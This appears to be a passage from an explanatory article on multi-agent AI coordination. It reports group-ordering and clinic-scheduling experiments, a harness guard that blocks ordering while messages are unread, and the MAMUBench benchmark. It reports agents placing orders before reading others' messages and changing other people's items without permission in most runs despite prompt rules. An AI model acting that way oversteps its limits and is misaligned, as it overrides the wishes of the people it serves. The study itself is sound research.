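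Across four models, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed orders. But in only 47% to 67% of them, the agent had the message in its context when it placed the order, because messages could arrive while it was in the middle of its turn. An agent that anticipated the others would have expected more messages and waited for them.

Paliskara and colleagues added a guard that blocks the agent from completing an order while it has unread messages. They repeated failed runs with the guard, and also repeated the same runs without it because a second attempt may succeed by luck.

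| Change to the repeated run | Claude Opus 5: request respected (%) | Claude Sonnet 5: request respected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only a designated leader may order | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| No ordering with unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Same guard, plus notes on the order and sign-off by each agent | 78.9 | 72.0 |

The guard rescued more orders than retrying did, by 28 percentage points for Opus and 32 for Sonnet. Choosing a leader made almost no difference, because a leader can also order before reading its messages.

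Rules in the prompt were less reliable. In a separate experiment, Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to order until everybody had chosen something, and not to change other people's items without permission. Success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet. But an agent still made at least one change that violated the special request in 73% of the Opus runs and 58% of the Sonnet runs. These rates come from new runs, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which come only from runs that had failed before.

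Instructions worked better in a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tries to get an urgent appointment from a full calendar. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Opus's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without these instructions. Four of the five models did at least as well without direct messages as with them, probably because agents could use the clinic's shared patient notes to look up what others had learned.

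In November, Paliskara and colleagues announced the release of three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

### What a score with a protocol measures

If Ana and Ben follow the four rules and get out every time, their success shows that the rules work and that the agents can follow them. It isn't evidence that either agent anticipates the other, because two short programs could do the same. Davidson and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier collaboration benchmarks generally assume all agents know the same structured protocol. Agents from different developers often won't share one.

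An experimenter can still learn something about anticipation by breaking the protocol. Suppose Ana has the four rules, but her new partner, Ben, only answers questions and volunteers nothing. By turn 3 she has received no colour, and none of the rules covers this. If she realises that Ben may be waiting for a question and asks him, she has anticipated his behaviour without help from the protocol. Running the same team with and without the protocol would also show how much the rules change its score. Luna's results with the playbook show that such rules can lower it.

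Someone who deploys agents may care only whether the whole system succeeds. For that purpose, a check that prevents a mistake is as good as an agent that avoids it, and may be more dependable. The guard on group orders worked whether or not the agents understood why they should wait.

However, it only makes an agent read the messages that have arrived, and cannot make it wait for one that a slower agent is still writing. The check in Peng and colleagues' game has a different limit. It works only if agents can attempt a wrong action without lasting harm. In the original door puzzle, a wrong press is final, and the harness cannot warn Ben without giving away the colour.
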